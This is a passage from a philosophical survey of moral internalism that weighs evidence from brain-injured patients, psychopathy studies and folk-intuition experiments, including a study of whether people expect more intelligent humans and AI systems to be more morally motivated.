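Michael Cholbi (2006) grants that patients with ventromedial frontal damage understand moral concepts, reason well about morality, and aren't just repeating other people's opinions, but he doubts that they hold the moral beliefs they express. Roskies replies to three of his arguments in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006).

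Cholbi first points out that good moral reasoning doesn't require moral belief. Anyone can work out that if enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them. Roskies replies that this skill alone wouldn't enable a patient to say whether selling people *is* wrong, yet patients answer such questions as other people do. Cholbi could say that patients only suppose slavery is wrong, but he would then have to explain how an injury turned their earlier belief into a supposition.

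His second argument is that we also judge what people believe by how they act and feel, and this evidence may outweigh what the patients say. Roskies asks how strictly he ties belief to motivation. If he means that nobody can believe an act is right without being motivated to do it, he has assumed internalism. If he means only that believers are usually motivated, a patient with a brain injury could easily be an exception.

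Cholbi also suggests that these patients are bad at recognising other people's beliefs, and so may be wrong about their own. But the study he relies on found that they struggle with a test of social blunders, which requires them to judge how a remark would make someone feel. They had no trouble with the standard test of understanding that someone else has a false belief.

Roskies has the stronger argument, because it would be strange if EVR had stopped believing that stealing is wrong when he could still explain why it is. She proposes that people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. She thinks that damage in adults cuts the route by which moral thoughts normally activate emotion and motivation. She compares the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who have trouble forming new memories but keep many of their old ones.

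She concludes from this model that the link between moral belief and motivation depends on how the brain is wired and is therefore contingent. This is a good reply to internalists who think moral judgments are ordinary beliefs. But a non-cognitivist could accept her model and say that a moral judgment includes the emotional response at the end of the pathway, so the injury leaves the patient with only part of a moral judgment. Anatomical evidence can't settle whether the judgment includes that response.

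### Are they unmoved?

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett and the psychologist Cordelia Fine doubt that the patients lack moral motivation. They also point out that internalism is most plausible for people's judgments about what they themselves ought to do in their actual situation. Kohlberg's dilemmas concern an imaginary husband. EVR may know what the husband should do and still fail to reach any conclusion about his own life. After listing sensible options in one test, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do, which sounds more like indecision than amoralism.

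The skin-conductance results don't settle the matter either. A weak response to a disturbing picture suggests weak emotion, but someone can be motivated to return a borrowed book while feeling almost nothing. None of these tests comes close to identifying an amoralist, which would take a patient who sincerely judged that she ought to return the book there and then but had no inclination to do it.

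EVR also mostly harmed himself. He made ruinous decisions about his own money, so his problem wasn't confined to morality. This makes him similar to Mele's depressed woman, and conditional internalists can treat him the same way. If he fails to do what he thinks best even for himself, he is practically irrational, which Smith's version of internalism allows for. VM damage therefore threatens, at most, simple internalism.

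### Unusual answers to dilemmas

A 2007 study in *Nature* by Michael Koenigs and colleagues complicated Roskies's claim that patients with VM damage judge normally. The researchers gave six such patients moral dilemmas. In one kind of dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you flip a switch that sends it towards one person instead. In another, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The patients gave ordinary answers about the switch, but they were more willing than other people to approve of harming someone with their own hands to save many others.

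The result suggests that emotion normally influences some of our moral judgments. It doesn't show that the patients fail to understand moral questions, since many utilitarian philosophers would also push the man, and the patients gave ordinary answers to most of the other dilemmas. It also doesn't show whether the patients' remaining judgments, including those that match everyone else's, motivate them.

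The age at injury seems to matter more. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned poorly about moral dilemmas, at a level that Kohlberg associated with young children. Roskies takes this to support her model, because the damage occurred before the region could help them learn moral concepts.

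Two cases are very little evidence, and a disrupted childhood could affect moral learning in many ways. But if Roskies is right, the two young adults aren't amoralists, since they never properly acquired moral concepts. That would fit deferred internalism, which allows unmoved judgments in people whose earlier moral judgments moved them. Externalists can explain the pattern too. A child may need emotion to learn which acts are wrong, even if she can use what she learned as an adult without feeling anything.

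### How psychologists identify psychopaths

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include charm, dishonesty, shallow emotions and a lack of guilt. As *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* (2024) explains, the most widely used diagnostic tool is the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which Robert Hare published in 1991. A clinician scores 20 items, usually from an interview and the person's records, for a maximum of 40 points. Hare's threshold for psychopathy is 30, but some researchers use a lower one.

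Some items used to diagnose psychopathy concern emotion and personality, and others concern conduct, such as impulsive behaviour and crime. Researchers therefore classify people as psychopaths partly because they seem remorseless and behave badly, so a psychopath's criminal record isn't independent proof that he lacks moral motivation. Many studies test students and members of the public who have filled in questionnaires about psychopathic traits, rather than diagnosed psychopaths.

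Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern diagnosis, compared one patient to a colour-blind man. The patient could talk about values, but Cleckley thought they meant nothing to him. If this is true of psychopaths generally, they can't be amoralists, because they don't really make moral judgments.

### Would it be wrong if the teacher allowed it?

The best-known evidence for moral colour-blindness comes from a task that developmental psychologists designed for children. A child hears about a pupil who talks in class and another who hits a classmate, then says whether each would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it. As Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and Blame* (2014), children as young as three say that talking would be fine but hitting would still be wrong. Psychologists call this the moral/conventional distinction.

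James Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths in 1995. They drew the distinction less clearly than other offenders did. They tended to say that even talking in class would be wrong if the teacher allowed it, whereas Blair had expected them to treat hitting as a mere breach of the rules. One explanation is that psychopaths lack empathy, so they don't see that the victim's suffering is a reason against hitting whatever the rules are, and all wrong acts look alike to them.

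Sackris offers a simpler explanation in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*. All ten men were in a secure institution and had good reason to appear strict about morality. He also notes that a very influential claim about psychopaths depended on only six of them, who failed to draw the distinction normally. Sackris goes too far when he says that every attempt to repeat the finding failed, since Blair and colleagues reported similar results from another study in the same year. But later work has mostly gone against the finding.

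The most important later study, *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012), tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. The prisoners had to sort the acts into two groups, so nobody could look virtuous by condemning everything. The total psychopathy score did not predict how well a prisoner did, but IQ and some individual components of psychopathy helped to predict it. Prisoners with more of the emotional traits did worse.

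Levy objects that the new format made the task easier. A man who saw only a faint difference between hitting a classmate and talking out of turn could still put them in separate groups. He could also succeed by knowing which acts other people condemn regardless of the rules. The study therefore doesn't prove that psychopaths have a normal sense of right and wrong. The researchers conclude only that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths *can't* know what is morally wrong.

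### Do psychopaths judge dilemmas differently?

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care* (2010), gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopaths, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions, all in the Netherlands. Like the patients in Koenigs's study, the participants read about flipping switches and pushing people off bridges. All three groups found hands-on harm harder to accept than indirect harm, and their judgments did not differ significantly (p = 0.81). The groups also gave similar answers when asked how important it is to keep promises or not to steal.

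This evidence that psychopaths make normal moral judgments has two weaknesses. First, the sample was so small that a comparison between the psychopaths and the men with no convictions had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, about 0.9 standard deviations. In four dilemmas, the psychopaths were 20 to 40 percentage points more willing to cause harm. Second, participants were asked "Would you do it?", which calls for a prediction or a choice, not a moral judgment.

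Researchers have since found that the wording of the question matters. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy and colleagues, 2013) tested 102 French students. Those with stronger psychopathic traits differed from the others in what they said they would do, but not in what they said was acceptable. This resembles the gap that externalists are looking for, but it is mild, and these students' moral motivation may simply have been weaker than average.

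*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 27 samples with 4,376 participants to test whether psychopathy correlates with unusual answers to sacrificial dilemmas like the footbridge or to tests based on Kohlberg's work. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Studies combined | Number of results | Average correlation |
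|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 0.14 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 17 | 0.16 |
| Kohlberg-style reasoning | 11 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Published | 20 | 0.18 |
| Unpublished | 7 | 0.03 (not significant) |

A correlation of 0.14 means psychopathy accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. Even this may exaggerate the moral deficit, because Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of abnormal judgment. The results also varied widely between studies, and most participants were students or members of the public. The meta-analysis didn't cover the moral/conventional task.

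Small averages can conceal differences, however. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) reports that different components of psychopathy are related to moral decisions in opposite ways, so a total score may hide both relationships. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 psychopathic offenders with 25 others and found the psychopaths more forgiving of accidental harm. In a 2015 study, *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, people with high psychopathy scores condemned physical harm as much as others did, but judged threatening someone to be no worse than a harmless act.

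The people in that last group aren't good candidates for amoralism, at least when it comes to threats, because an amoralist has to think the act is wrong. A man who terrifies his neighbour and sees nothing wrong with it has made a different moral judgment rather than ignored his own.

It also matters whether a psychopath is giving their own opinion or society's. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on dilemmas, describes an experiment in which some participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people with stronger psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. If psychopaths used moral words only in Hare's inverted-commas sense, we would expect their "own" opinions to match what they think society's are. An experiment like this could test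 that directly, but it would need diagnosed psychopaths rather than volunteers recruited online.

Recent reviewers have become more sceptical that psychopaths have any general moral deficit. Sackris quotes a systematic review of 25 years of research by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues (2020), who concluded that diagnosed psychopaths seem "equally capable" of moral judgment. Sackris and Larsen have written together, so they aren't independent, but Marshall and colleagues found broadly similar results in their meta-analysis.

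Brain scans haven't given new support to the older view. Some researchers attributed psychopathy to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear and other emotions, but Philip Deming and Koenigs found no reduced activity there in a 2020 meta-analysis of 25 imaging studies. An earlier meta-analysis, which included 16 of the same publications, had found a reduction. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* (2021) treats its results as preliminary. In any case, a difference on a scan wouldn't tell us much about moral judgment unless psychopaths also judged differently.

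### Do psychopaths not care?

Even if psychopaths do make ordinary moral judgments, whether they care about them is a separate question. Cima and colleagues infer that they "simply don't care", but the researchers didn't measure moral motivation. They had the men's criminal records, their checklist scores, and a stress test in which the psychopaths' levels of the hormone cortisol didn't rise significantly.

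The psychopathic offenders' criminal records can't support the inference that they are amoralists. More than a third of the non-psychopathic offenders had been convicted of murder, and they gave the same answers to the dilemmas. If bad conduct plus normal judgment made someone an amoralist, they would be amoralists too. It is more natural to think that many of them had some motivation not to kill, but that anger or greed outweighed it.

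In 1997, Blair and colleagues came closer to measuring concern for others by showing pictures to 18 psychopaths. The men's skin responded less than other prisoners' did to crying faces, but normally to threatening pictures such as a shark's open mouth. This deficit is narrower than EVR's and fits the popular idea of a psychopath better. But the men still responded somewhat to the crying faces, and internalists need only a trace of motivation to defend their view.

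Sackris raises a different problem for the idea that psychopaths lack moral motivation because their emotions are weak. If emotion drives decisions in general, he argues, weak emotion should also make it hard for psychopaths to choose their food or clothes. Someone with VM damage may have this trouble, but psychopaths seem to pursue money, sex and status without much difficulty, which makes them look more like Wallace's cynic than a depressed person.

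Cleckley describes psychopaths as failing to plan ahead or learn from punishment. A conditional internalist such as Smith can therefore say that they are practically irrational, and that we shouldn't expect their moral judgments to motivate them reliably. Refuting Smith's view would take a rational amoralist, who would have to be much better than most diagnosed psychopaths at looking after himself.

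### Could any patient decide the dispute?

Researchers might solve all these problems and find a man who answers every moral question normally, defends his answers well, and has no detectable motivation to act on them. Externalists and internalists could still disagree about him as they do about Patrick, with each side using its own theory to interpret the evidence. Both sides need a way to recognise moral judgments without relying on either theory.

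Victor Kumar suggests in *Psychopathy and Internalism* (2016) that we treat moral judgment as a natural kind, a category that scientists discover rather than one we define. People could recognise samples of gold long before chemists found out what gold is. Once chemists knew, they could examine a doubtful nugget without first arguing about what the word "gold" means. Similarly, Kumar thinks we can begin with clear examples of moral judgment, find the features that go together, explain how these judgments work, and then examine the doubtful cases.

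He draws the features from research on the moral/conventional distinction. When people judge that an act is morally wrong, they typically treat the wrong as serious, as holding in other places, as independent of authority, and as objective. Motivation isn't on the list, so the test doesn't favour either side. The features form a cluster, so a judgment can have some of them without the others.

Kumar accepted Blair's evidence that psychopaths draw the distinction poorly. By his test, they therefore have only a partial capacity for moral judgment. He says they make only "proto" moral judgments, so they aren't clear counterexamples to internalism. He still thinks psychopathy is awkward for internalists, because he doubts they can explain why psychopaths' moral judgment is impaired.

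The method is more defensible than this verdict. If psychopaths draw the distinction about as well as other people of similar intelligence, as Aharoni and colleagues' results suggest, then the same test implies that they make moral judgments. Any psychopath with no moral motivation would then be a counterexample to simple internalism. An internalist who had accepted the test couldn't cite his indifference as proof that he makes no moral judgments.

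Sackris rejects the method itself. He agrees with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley, who searched for a feature shared by all moral judgments and concluded that there isn't one. He adds that moral judgments, such as those about harm and fairness, involve varied brain processes that we also use for nonmoral judgments. If we have no special capacity for moral judgment, he argues, an illness can't disable moral judgment and leave our other reasoning intact.

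The last step doesn't follow. A wine taster who loses her sense of smell becomes a poor judge of wine but can still judge chess positions well, although no part of her brain is reserved for wine. A psychopath might likewise be poor at certain moral judgments because he lacks one thing they depend on, such as a response to other people's fear. A cluster also doesn't need a feature that every member shares, or a single location in the brain. But Sackris is right that the features must reliably occur together for the cluster to be a natural kind. If people often judge that an act is seriously wrong, but wrong only because of a local custom, then the features in Kumar's cluster occur together less reliably than his account requires.

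Kumar also needs a reason to leave motivation off the list, since in most people it accompanies moral judgment. Philosophers' disagreement about motivation isn't reason enough, and an internalist may suggest that motivation explains the other features. Perhaps we treat cruelty as wrong whatever the authorities say because we are so strongly set against it. But adding motivation to the list wouldn't rescue simple internalism, because a judgment can lack one typical feature of a cluster and still belong to it. A moral judgment without motivation would be unusual but possible. To establish a necessary connection, the internalist would have to show that motivation is essential to moral judgment, as atomic structure is to gold.

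Many internalists will refuse to treat their view as a hypothesis about a natural kind, because they think it is true by virtue of our concept of a moral judgment. They are entitled to refuse, but they then have to defend that claim about the concept without relying on laboratory evidence.

For anyone who accepts Kumar's test, the patients with VM damage matter more than the psychopaths. Roskies, citing Saver and Damasio, says that these patients don't seem to have lost the moral/conventional distinction. If so, they count as making moral judgments under a standard that doesn't require motivation. The remaining question is whether a patient like EVR, convinced that he ought to keep a particular promise today, has even a slight inclination to keep it.

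## Do ordinary people think an unmoved moral judge is possible?

Internalists who defend their view as a truth about our concept of moral judgment can set aside brain scans and criminal records more easily than what people who use the concept say about it. Internalists and their opponents both claim that ordinary usage supports them, and since 2002 researchers have been describing characters like Patrick to members of the public and asking whether these characters make moral judgments.

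Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, give two reasons to ask ordinary people whether an unmoved moral judge is possible. First, metaethicists usually have a theory to protect, so their intuitions about amoralists may be more biased than those of people without one. Second, the answers can help test the non-cognitivist view that two people who disagree about abortion have clashing attitudes. If most people would say that someone has a moral opinion whatever her attitudes are, they probably don't understand moral disagreement that way.

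### Early results in favour of externalism

Shaun Nichols published the first study in 2002. He told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. When Nichols asked whether John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong, 85% said yes. Nichols took this as evidence against Smith's conditional internalism, because John seems rational.

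Björnsson and colleagues found several faults in the study. As Richard Joyce had pointed out, the story doesn't say that John is rational in Smith's sense. It says that he has no emotional reaction, but not that he has no motivation at all. Readers who want to blame a murderer may also credit him with whatever understanding they think blame requires. The result also didn't hold up when the researchers repeated the study word for word with 93 people recruited online, only 48% of whom said that John understands.

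Two members of that team had already run a larger study. In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund (2013) gave six short stories to 176 people, nearly all of them students. In the simplest story, Anna watches a television programme about a famine in Sudan and is not at all motivated to give money. The researchers asked whether it could be that Anna thinks she is morally required to give, and 76% said yes.

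In the stories that added details about Anna, the figure was 79% both when she was mentally healthy and when she was deeply depressed, 60% when she was apathetic, and 42% when she was a psychopath. The last story described a society in which nobody is ever motivated to give to the starving, and 72% said its citizens could still think they were required to.

These answers count against simple internalism, and they don't fit conditional internalism either. People accepted the depressed Anna and the healthy one equally often, but a conditional internalist would expect them to accept only the depressed one.

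The story about a whole society was a poor test of communal internalism, because its citizens might be moved by their other moral judgments. Strandberg and Björklund therefore ran a follow-up about a society in which nobody is ever motivated to do *anything* that people there classify as morally required. Still, 81% said that these people could really think they were required to do these things. Bedke's intuition about Amoralsville, where moral talk is only a fad, doesn't seem to be widely shared.

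Participants were less likely to accept an unmoved Anna when she was a psychopath. About half of those who had studied some philosophy, and about a third of the rest, said that a psychopath could think she was required to give. Strandberg and Björklund suspect that many people think someone without empathy can't make moral judgments at all. That view differs from thinking that every moral judgment needs a motive, and it would explain why most participants accepted the other unmoved Annas.

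### Understanding and believing

Björnsson and colleagues then designed a case that rules out a hidden motive. Their Anna is buying a phone, and the shop has two identical ones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. She thinks that not taking it would be a typical example of what she classifies as "morally wrong", but she has no desire at all to take it and tells the cashier she doesn't care which one she gets. The story explains that she lacks compassion and empathy. Because she would lose nothing by taking the left phone, self-interest can't be outweighing a weak moral motive.

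The researchers asked some participants whether Anna *understands* that it is wrong not to choose the left phone, others whether she *believes* it, and others whether she *herself thinks* it. They also varied the story. The table shows the percentage who said yes. Between 33 and 88 people answered each question.

| Anna's situation | Understands | Believes | Herself thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the other phone, struggles, later feels guilty | 85% | 80% | not asked |
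| Listless after a personal crisis | 81% | 70% | not asked |
| Psychopath buying a phone | 76% | 46% | 49% |
| Psychopath who shoots at a motorcycle | 62% | 44% | not asked |
| Psychopath who shoots a hiker | 58% | 37% | not asked |
| No explanation for her indifference | 55% | 36% | not asked |
| Calls acts "wrong" only because others do | 51% | 45% | 20% |

When Anna, the psychopath, bought a phone, the choice of verb in the question shifted people's answers by 30 percentage points. The researchers wondered whether people say that Anna "understands" so that they can blame her. But people credited her with less understanding when she killed someone than when she bought a phone, and those who blamed her more for the purchase were no more likely to say that she understood.

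Björnsson and colleagues conclude that most people probably have an internalist idea of moral belief. In the main sample, 54% denied that the psychopath believes it is wrong, which is too close to an even split to show much. The replications are better evidence, because only 34% of American college students said that she believes it is wrong, and only 32% of a Swedish sample said that she herself thinks so.

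The rest of the pattern fits conditional internalism. People were readier to grant Anna a moral belief when something familiar, such as a personal crisis, explained her indifference than when nothing did. The researchers suggest that we assume moral judgments come with motivation and make exceptions when we can see what has gone wrong. But externalists can also explain this pattern. If people who think an act wrong nearly always have some motive to avoid it, unexplained indifference is good evidence that someone doesn't think it wrong.

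The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to. Both found that most people doubt the psychopath's moral opinions. They disagree about the case in which Anna's indifference has no explanation. In the famine study, 76% said that she could think she was required to give, but in the phone study only 36% said that she believed she was choosing wrongly, though that sample had just 36 people, 13 of whom gave this answer. The cases also differ. Someone might think that giving to famine relief is a duty and still find it unremarkable that Anna has no wish to give, but not caring at all is strange when helping requires no sacrifice.

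The last row of the table tests Hare's suggestion that amoralists only report what other people call wrong. Anna does only that in this version, yet 45% said she believes her choice is wrong, almost the same as the 46% who said this of the psychopath. Björnsson and colleagues infer that "believes" answers are weak evidence of whether people see a genuine moral judgment, so the psychopath result gives externalists little support.

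But on the "herself thinks" question, which comes closest to asking about Anna's own opinion, 49% said yes about the psychopath and 20% about the woman who only reports what others say. If everyone who said yes about the psychopath had interpreted her in Hare's way, the two figures should have been about equal. Some people evidently think that the psychopath has her own view about what is wrong and doesn't care.

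### Knowing without believing

In *Moral internalism, amoralist skepticism and the factivity effect*, Shields (2016) thinks the difference between "understands" and "believes" is part of a general pattern. Verbs like "know" and "understand" are factive, meaning they imply the truth of what follows. For example, someone can believe that an open shop is shut, but can't know it. Shields's "factivity effect" is that people lean towards externalism when a story or question uses a factive verb, and towards internalism when it uses a non-factive verb like "believe" or "think".

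The same effect may influence philosophers. Shields points out that externalists tend to describe amoralists with factive verbs. Svavarsdóttir's Patrick *knew* what was right, and Brink's amoralist *recognizes* moral considerations. Dreier, an internalist, asks instead whether we would attribute a *belief* to the indifferent politician.

To check that the effect didn't depend on two particular words, Shields told 93 people about a woman called Jane who agrees that an act is wrong but says she doesn't care. They rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 7, averaging 6.0 for the statement that she "knows" she shouldn't do it and 2.7 for the statement that she "thinks" she shouldn't. Shields then looked for an explanation in three further studies.

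One of them again tested Hare's idea that people may say Jane "understands" an act is wrong because she understands that society condemns it. Shields therefore chose two acts that society doesn't agree about, having an abortion to avoid parenthood and smoking marijuana for fun. In the abortion story, Jane's friend argues that it would be wrong. Jane agrees, adds that she doesn't care at all if she does what's wrong, and has the abortion. The effect persisted, although there was no consensus for Jane to report. However, Shields could use the answers of only 77 of the 400 participants, because it makes little sense to ask people whether Jane understands that an act is wrong if they think it isn't.

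Another study tested whether people deny that Jane believes an act is wrong because they consider only what is going through her mind at the time. We don't lose our beliefs when we fall asleep, and other researchers had found that reminding people of this can make them more willing to attribute beliefs. In Shields's story, a shop mistakenly charges Jane $15 for $150 headphones. Her friend Sandy says it would be wrong to buy them at that price. Jane agrees but doesn't care, so she buys them anyway and listens to music while Sandy naps. The 307 participants said that Sandy, though asleep, understood and believed that the purchase was wrong. They still said that Jane understood this but didn't believe it.

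The last study gave some support to the idea that people associate moral belief with moral emotion. Shields told 139 people either that Jane "understands" or that she "believes" she is doing wrong, and asked how guilty she felt. Those who read "believes" thought she felt more guilt, but the choice of verb accounted for less than 5% of the variation in answers. This Jane also never says that she doesn't care, so the study shows what people expect of an ordinary wrongdoer, not of an amoralist.

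The effect is awkward because most philosophers think that knowledge requires belief. On this view, if Jane knows that the purchase is wrong, she must also believe it, so people who say that she knows but doesn't believe contradict themselves. Shields considers three possibilities. People may be wrong that she knows, as internalists will say, or wrong that she doesn't believe, as externalists will say, or they may be right about both because moral knowledge doesn't require moral belief. He admits that his results don't settle which is correct.

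The factivity effect also can't explain the famine study, where 76% gave the externalist answer although the question used "thinks", which isn't factive.

### Thick and thin belief

Buckwalter and Turri (2017), in *In the Thick of Moral Motivation*, try to remove the contradiction by distinguishing two kinds of belief. A person has a "thin" belief that the Earth orbits the sun if they represent this as true and store it as information. A "thick" belief requires something more, such as emotionally endorsing the idea, openly asserting it, or acting in ways that make sense if it is true.

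A belief is thick because of how the person holds it. This sense of "thick" is unrelated to thick concepts such as "cruel", which are called thick because they seem both to describe and to evaluate. Someone could have a thick belief about the solar system, or a thin belief that a nurse was cruel.

Buckwalter and Turri illustrate the distinction with an earlier experiment about Karen, a student whose parents taught her that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. She still accepts this, but she knows what her physics teachers want and gives the right answer in her exam. Nearly half of the people who read the story said that Karen knows the Earth goes round the sun but doesn't believe it. When researchers asked instead whether she thinks so "at least on some level", many more people said yes. Perhaps people think she has a thin belief but not a thick one.

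If so, the internalist may be right about thick moral beliefs and the externalist about thin ones. Buckwalter and Turri tested this with stories about people who used to care. In one, based on Stocker's example, a politician has lost all motivation to help the poor. In a "very jaded" version, he won't help them even when he would lose almost nothing by it. In another story, a sandwich shop worker who is angry at his boss no longer has any motivation to be honest about his hours. To elicit judgments about thick belief, they asked some participants whether the man *believes* he ought to help the poor or be honest. They asked others whether he *thinks* so "at least on some level", to elicit judgments about thin belief.

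| Character | Thick belief | Thin belief |
|---|---|---|
| Jaded politician | 60% | 78% |
| Very jaded politician | 46% | 69% |
| Politician who never cared about the poor | 0% | 6% |
| Worker who lies about his hours | 17% | 76% |
| The same worker, aware of no moral reason to lie | 16% | 55% |
| Copy editor who has stopped correcting commas | 65% | 87% |

The politician who never cared is a control case. If people thought that everyone believes in helping the poor "on some level", they would have said that he does too, but almost nobody did. Responses to the copy editor, who remembers why comma splices are ungrammatical but has lost all motivation to correct them, suggest that the pattern isn't specific to morality.

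The lying worker is the most striking case, because changing the question reversed the majority. But he may not be a clear example of an unmoved moral judge, since readers might suppose that he no longer thinks he owes his boss the truth. The second version of the story was meant to rule this out, and in that version the share of readers who attributed thin belief to him dropped to 55%, which is not reliably more than half.

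The 60% for the jaded politician is awkward too, because internalism is supposed to be true of thick beliefs. Buckwalter and Turri reply that helping the poor is an "imperfect" duty, which a person can fulfil by doing enough over a lifetime, so he may already have shown all the motivation internalism requires. But his past efforts would be enough only for deferred internalism, since simple internalism requires some motivation for as long as he thinks he ought to help.

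It is also doubtful that the word "think" signals thin belief. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that it does, and that this is why so many people in the famine study gave externalist answers. But in the phone study the figures for "believes" and "herself thinks" were almost the same, and Shields found that people firmly denied that Jane "thinks" she shouldn't buy the headphones. The externalist answers were probably due mostly to the phrase "at least on some level".

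Buckwalter and Turri conclude that the dispute between internalists and externalists is "merely verbal", since each side is right about one kind of belief. They acknowledge that philosophers also have arguments that don't depend on intuitions about cases, such as Smith's argument about good people who change their minds.

The conclusion is too generous to internalists. Externalists can accept that some states include motivation, and thick belief is partly defined by such things as emotion and action. They need only a thin moral belief held without any motivation. An internalist would have to reply that a thin belief about what is wrong isn't a moral judgment, but that is what the two sides already disagree about. Non-cognitivists also have a problem, because if a thick belief is a thin belief with something added, even a thick moral belief is partly an ordinary belief about how things are.

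### Do people expect a more intelligent agent to care?

In the studies so far, researchers told people that someone had no moral motivation and asked about her moral judgment. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) told people how intelligent an agent was and asked, among other things, how morally motivated it would be. Across nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, they compared people's expectations of humans and AI systems. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

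Three of the studies separated moral competence from moral motivation. Competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action is right or wrong. Motivation covered avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. The researchers told participants that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so that participants wouldn't take it to include moral goodness.

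In one study, 353 people read about an agent of high or low intelligence. They expected the more intelligent agent to be more morally competent and more morally motivated. In another, 362 people rated an agent of very low intelligence, either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI, then rated it again after reading that a breakthrough had made it superhumanly intelligent. Expected moral motivation rose for both, but about twice as much for the AI (1.07 standard deviations, against 0.56 for Tom). In the last study, 365 people said directly how much such a breakthrough would change the agent. They again expected moral motivation to increase, but by about the same amount for Tom and the AI.

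The finding that people expect intelligence to bring moral motivation is solid, at least for the mainly British samples. The evidence that this effect is larger for AI isn't solid, because two of these three studies didn't find that difference for moral motivation.

The expectation may come from a halo effect, the tendency to assume other good things about a stranger after learning one, rather than from any view about moral judgment. Myers and Everett argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because people expected competence to rise more than motivation. A halo effect could still explain part of the rise, and asking about an unrelated virtue, such as patience, would test this more directly.

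The expectation doesn't make people internalists either. They may think that moral concern normally comes with intelligence and understanding but can be missing. That view would fit their expectation that cleverer agents usually care more about morality. It would also fit the phone study, in which most people said that Anna understood her choice was wrong, although they had been told that she didn't care at all.

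### What can a survey show about necessity?

Internalism is a claim about every possible case, so it is hard to test by asking people about a few. Strandberg and Björklund asked whether it *could* be the case that Anna thinks she is required to give. They meant to ask whether the description is coherent, but as Björnsson and colleagues point out, people also use "could" to talk about what is possible given the evidence. If a man comes in wearing a dry coat and someone asks "Could he have walked here in the rain?", we may say no, meaning that he evidently didn't, without claiming that the idea is incoherent.

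Because of this ambiguity, the "no" answers don't show that people are internalists. A person who says that a psychopath couldn't think she is required to give may mean only that it is very unlikely. The "yes" answers are harder for internalists to explain away. Someone who accepts that Anna has no motivation, and thinks that moral judgments must come with some, should say no on either reading.

However, people may say yes to almost any question that begins "Could it be the case that...". None of the six stories described something plainly impossible, such as a married bachelor, so we can't tell how many participants would have said yes to that too.

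Björnsson and colleagues avoided the word by asking what Anna actually believes. This removes the ambiguity, but the question no longer tests necessity, because an externalist who takes indifference as evidence that she lacks the belief can also answer no. Their stories also put "morally wrong" in quotation marks whenever they describe how Anna classifies her choices. The researchers wanted to avoid saying outright that she makes moral judgments, but the quotation marks may have suggested that she doesn't mean the words seriously.

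Even a survey with a perfectly clear question couldn't settle whether an amoralist is possible, because people can be wrong about what is possible. For example, no villager could be a barber who shaves all the villagers who don't shave themselves, and nobody else, because he would have to shave himself if and only if he didn't. Yet many people would say that such a barber could exist. An internalist could say that the amoralist is impossible in a similarly unobvious way, but she would then need a proof, as there is for the barber, and couldn't just appeal to what everyone finds obvious.

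Philosophers disagree about how much this kind of evidence matters to their work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* notes that some see themselves as deriving moral principles without appeal to contingent facts about human psychology. Shields argues in his dissertation, *Amoralists, Inverted Commas, and the Puzzle of Moral Internalism*, that evidence about our shared concepts does bear on the dispute over amoralists. He has a good case against internalists who rely on those concepts, such as Smith, who counts his practicality requirement as a platitude that anyone who has mastered moral language is disposed to accept.

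The surveys make that hard to maintain without further argument. More than a third of participants said Anna had a moral belief even when the story gave no reason for her indifference, and three-quarters agreed that she could think she ought to help the starving. Smith can reply that other things these people say about morality implicitly commit them to the requirement, but he would have to show that they do. Externalists also need to explain why so many people who say that Anna understands her choice is wrong won't say that she believes it.

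## Would a fully informed and rational agent have to care about morality?

Smith allows that Patrick may sincerely judge that he ought to help and still not care, but only if Patrick is irrational. Whether Smith is right depends on what rationality demands and what reasons Patrick has, which we can't learn by asking people how they use moral words. Perhaps everyone has a reason to do what morality requires, or perhaps only people who already care about the things it protects have one.

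### Three claims about Patrick

Philosophers often confuse internalism, reasons internalism and moral rationalism. Only internalism is about what happens in Patrick's mind when he judges that he ought to help. Reasons internalists think that whether he has a reason to help depends on his present motives, while moral rationalists think that if he is obliged to help, he has a reason to. Either view could be true even if he had never thought about whether he ought to help.

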